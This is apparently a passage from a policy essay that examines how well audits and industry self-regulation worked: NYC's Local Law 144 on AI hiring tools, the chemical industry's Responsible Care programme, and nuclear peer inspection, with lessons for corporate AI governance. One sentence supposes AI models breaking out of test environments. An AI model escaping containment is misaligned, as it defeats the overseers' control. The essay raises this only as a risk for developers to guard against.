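If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to act on it. The hope is that applicants will avoid unfair employers, and that employers will therefore buy fairer tools.

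Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

### How employers could decide that the law didn't apply

Wright and colleagues could not conclude from those figures that non-compliance was widespread, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, a tool is covered if its score has a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and CV have 30 per cent each. If the employer changes the weights to 33 for the tool, 34 for the interview and 33 for the CV, the tool has almost the same influence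 but needs no audit, so two employers could use the same software and only one would have to comply.

The employer makes this judgement itself, and nobody outside can see the weights. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. A missing report might mean that the employer had no such tool, had never heard of the law, had decided that its tool was exempt or was hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They also could not calculate what share of employers obeyed the law, because nobody knew how many it covered.

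Employers had good reason to interpret the rules narrowly. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. But publishing a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that might cost far more, so a lawyer could reasonably advise a client that breaking the audit law was the smaller risk.

The published reports fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students started searching. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves employers hid bad results, but the favourable reports are weak evidence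 about hiring software in general.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some periods of past data if the report discloses the omission.

The law changed some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, so applicants in other cities gained nothing. The researchers mostly sampled employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and compliance may have improved after the law's first months.

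### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

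The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including problems with the auditor's independence and the quality of the data. The agency had mostly not used its own investigation procedures and had not asked the city's technology office for help. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. If even those audits had so many possible faults, there is little reason to assume that employers that published nothing were complying.

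The two accounts differ on whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to start its own investigations. The state's auditors concluded that it may look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely does, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It attributed its reliance on complaints to limited resources, and it refused to set up a process for finding unreported violations or to investigate every violation the auditors had identified. Employers that published nothing therefore still faced little risk of enforcement.

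The city's own agencies have a similar problem. According to City & State (2026), a state audit of the city government's management of AI found in August 2026 that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesman for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more use of AI, and finding out which would require checking the agencies' systems.

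The insurer's steering committee has the same loophole if teams choose which tools to submit. A security team could find some of the unsubmitted tools by comparing the company's inventory with its payments to AI suppliers.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe its ten principles and six codes, which cover more than 100 management practices, such as preparing for emergencies and preventing pollution.

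The codes required activities but set no targets. A company had to reduce waste, for example, but it decided how much and could start by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

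King and Lenox tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. Then they compared each plant with others of its kind:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and industry

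The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but that comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress.

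The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same ten years, including a sharp drop after Responsible Care began. But the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members kept improving at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have shielded companies from criticism, leaving campaigners to concentrate on non-members.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures that are easy to misread in this way. Its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 14 per cent and sulphur oxides by 39 per cent since 2017, relative to their output. The report gives no figures for non-members, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction the programme caused.

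### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The programme looks better when judged by accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had 1.59 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but they were also larger and more dangerous. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins, the study used a pollution law that already required some companies to cut certain air pollutants. The programme's pollution code cost these companies little extra, so they were more likely to join. The law had little bearing on accidents such as pressure vessel explosions, so differences in accidents that follow from this legal pressure should reflect membership.

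In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate by one method that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a cut of 69 per cent. That seems too large, because it implies that members would otherwise have had 4.3 accidents for every 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members. The estimate is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller cut of 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants, though that would still be a worthwhile reduction of roughly 30 per cent.

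Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a financial explanation for why the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and closer attention from managers can prevent some explosions fairly cheaply. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant, and the law did not regulate many of the pollutants. Chief executives also had to discuss their safety records with their peers, which may have drawn their attention to a problem they already had reason to solve.

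If this is right, self-regulation mostly helps companies act on their own interests. An AI developer that agrees with its rivals to stop models from breaking out of test environments has some reason to keep that promise, because an escape would be embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits. It has less reason to pay for precautions against a pandemic that would mainly harm other people.

### Certifying the chemical companies

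Critics said that nobody checked the trade association's members. The association eventually responded by requiring each company, from 2005, to have an outside certifier examine its programme.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant change in the number or severity of accidents. The accident result is less conclusive, because serious accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Plants report their emissions every year, so the pollution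 result is harder to dismiss.

A certifier can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions, sets its own goals and reviews them. If the goals are modest, the company can meet them and keep its certificate while its emissions hardly change. The same weakness is the main reason for caution about ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for certifying a company's AI management system. The chemical studies show that an outside checker is not enough when the company still chooses its own targets, though they don't show that such certificates are useless.

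The programme may have been more successful at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* measures how far an accident at one company hurt other chemical companies. That spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Self-regulation may simply have shielded companies from the effects of each other's accidents, but if Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's findings on accidents are correct, outsiders may also have been right to worry less.

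### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

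These findings can both hold, because a regulator can inspect often without threatening any particular company. A company that promises to reform under threat of a penalty has less reason to follow through once the penalty is unlikely. Frequent inspections continue whatever the company has promised, and they reassure careful companies that their competitors are not gaining an advantage by cheating.

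Plants with poor records seldom followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2008), an earlier working paper, found strong evidence that self-policing was meaningful at plants with clean records, but no such evidence at plants with worse ones. So self-regulation works best for the companies that need it least. Some of the apparent benefit may also arise because companies that volunteer differ from those that don't. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

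The American nuclear industry comes closest to successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, a political scientist, judged that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a federal regulator with the power to close a plant. It twice gave the regulator its own critical assessments, and in one case the regulator inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. Operators therefore knew that ignoring their peers could get a plant closed.

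Nuclear operators are also hard to copy because there were few of them and regulation limited competition, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival. The White House Accord on AI also covers only a few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no federal agency has the kind of power over their models that nuclear regulators have over reactors.

### Evidence on AI programmes themselves

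Most figures on corporate AI governance come from surveys and company disclosures, which are weak evidence of results because they seldom record what a committee stopped. Even with the public reports under Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues could not tell whether discrimination in hiring had risen or fallen.

A company can test its own forms more rigorously by using the Norwegian hospitals' method. Suppose the insurer has ten teams that use the AI assistant for similar work, and it draws lots to choose which five start using a new review form first. The assistant normally makes 30 wrong promises of payment in every 10,000 messages, and the form halves that rate. After 40,000 messages on each side, the insurer would expect 60 wrong promises from the teams with the form and 120 from the others. Chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 13, so the benefit would be easy to see. If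 no gap appeared, the insurer could drop the form or rewrite it before requiring it everywhere.

This works because wrong promises are common. Catastrophes are rare, so the insurer would have to compare the teams on a substitute measure, such as how often staff report odd behaviour by the assistant.

### Inspection, penalties, knowledge and the power to stop work

The programmes differ most in who could check a company's conduct and what that person could do about it.

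| Programme | Who checked | What a company risked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives | Probably fewer accidents; no faster progress on pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | An outside certifier | Failing to meet a condition of membership | No detectable further gain |
| Local Law 144 | An auditor hired by the employer, and a city agency that waited for complaints | Fines that the agency rarely pursued, or a lawsuit over published results | Unknown |
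| Nuclear operators' institute | Other operators' inspectors, with a federal regulator behind them | A shutdown | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgement |

Outside inspection seems to matter mainly when the inspector looks at conduct or results and the company can't choose what to show. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge it. New York's agency was independent, but it did not use the technical help it had available and missed most of the problems that the state's auditors found. Boards of ordinary companies have a similar problem when their directors lack expertise.

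The size of a penalty matters less than whether obeying is cheaper than disobeying. Under Local Law 144, an employer with a biased tool could lose more by obeying the law than by breaking it. Lawmakers could have changed that by requiring every employer, including those that believed they were exempt, to file its audit with the city, and by setting the fine for hiding a result higher than the likely cost of a bad one.

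The evidence for the power to stop work is the weakest, because it rests largely on the nuclear case and the reasoning behind surgical checklists. A checklist question helps only if a nurse who hears the wrong answer can delay the operation, even when the surgeon is impatient. Legislators have struggled to create that authority by law, and the banks that had to set up risk committees after 2008 showed no measurable fall in risk.

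No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the successful programmes also had other advantages. Nuclear operators had a recent accident to learn from, and the surgical teams in Norway had researchers working with them. A company that copies the inspection and the penalties may therefore not get the same result. But an insurer can easily check whether its staff have the power to stop work by asking the most junior person on the AI review team to switch off the assistant during a drill and seeing whether anyone overrules them.
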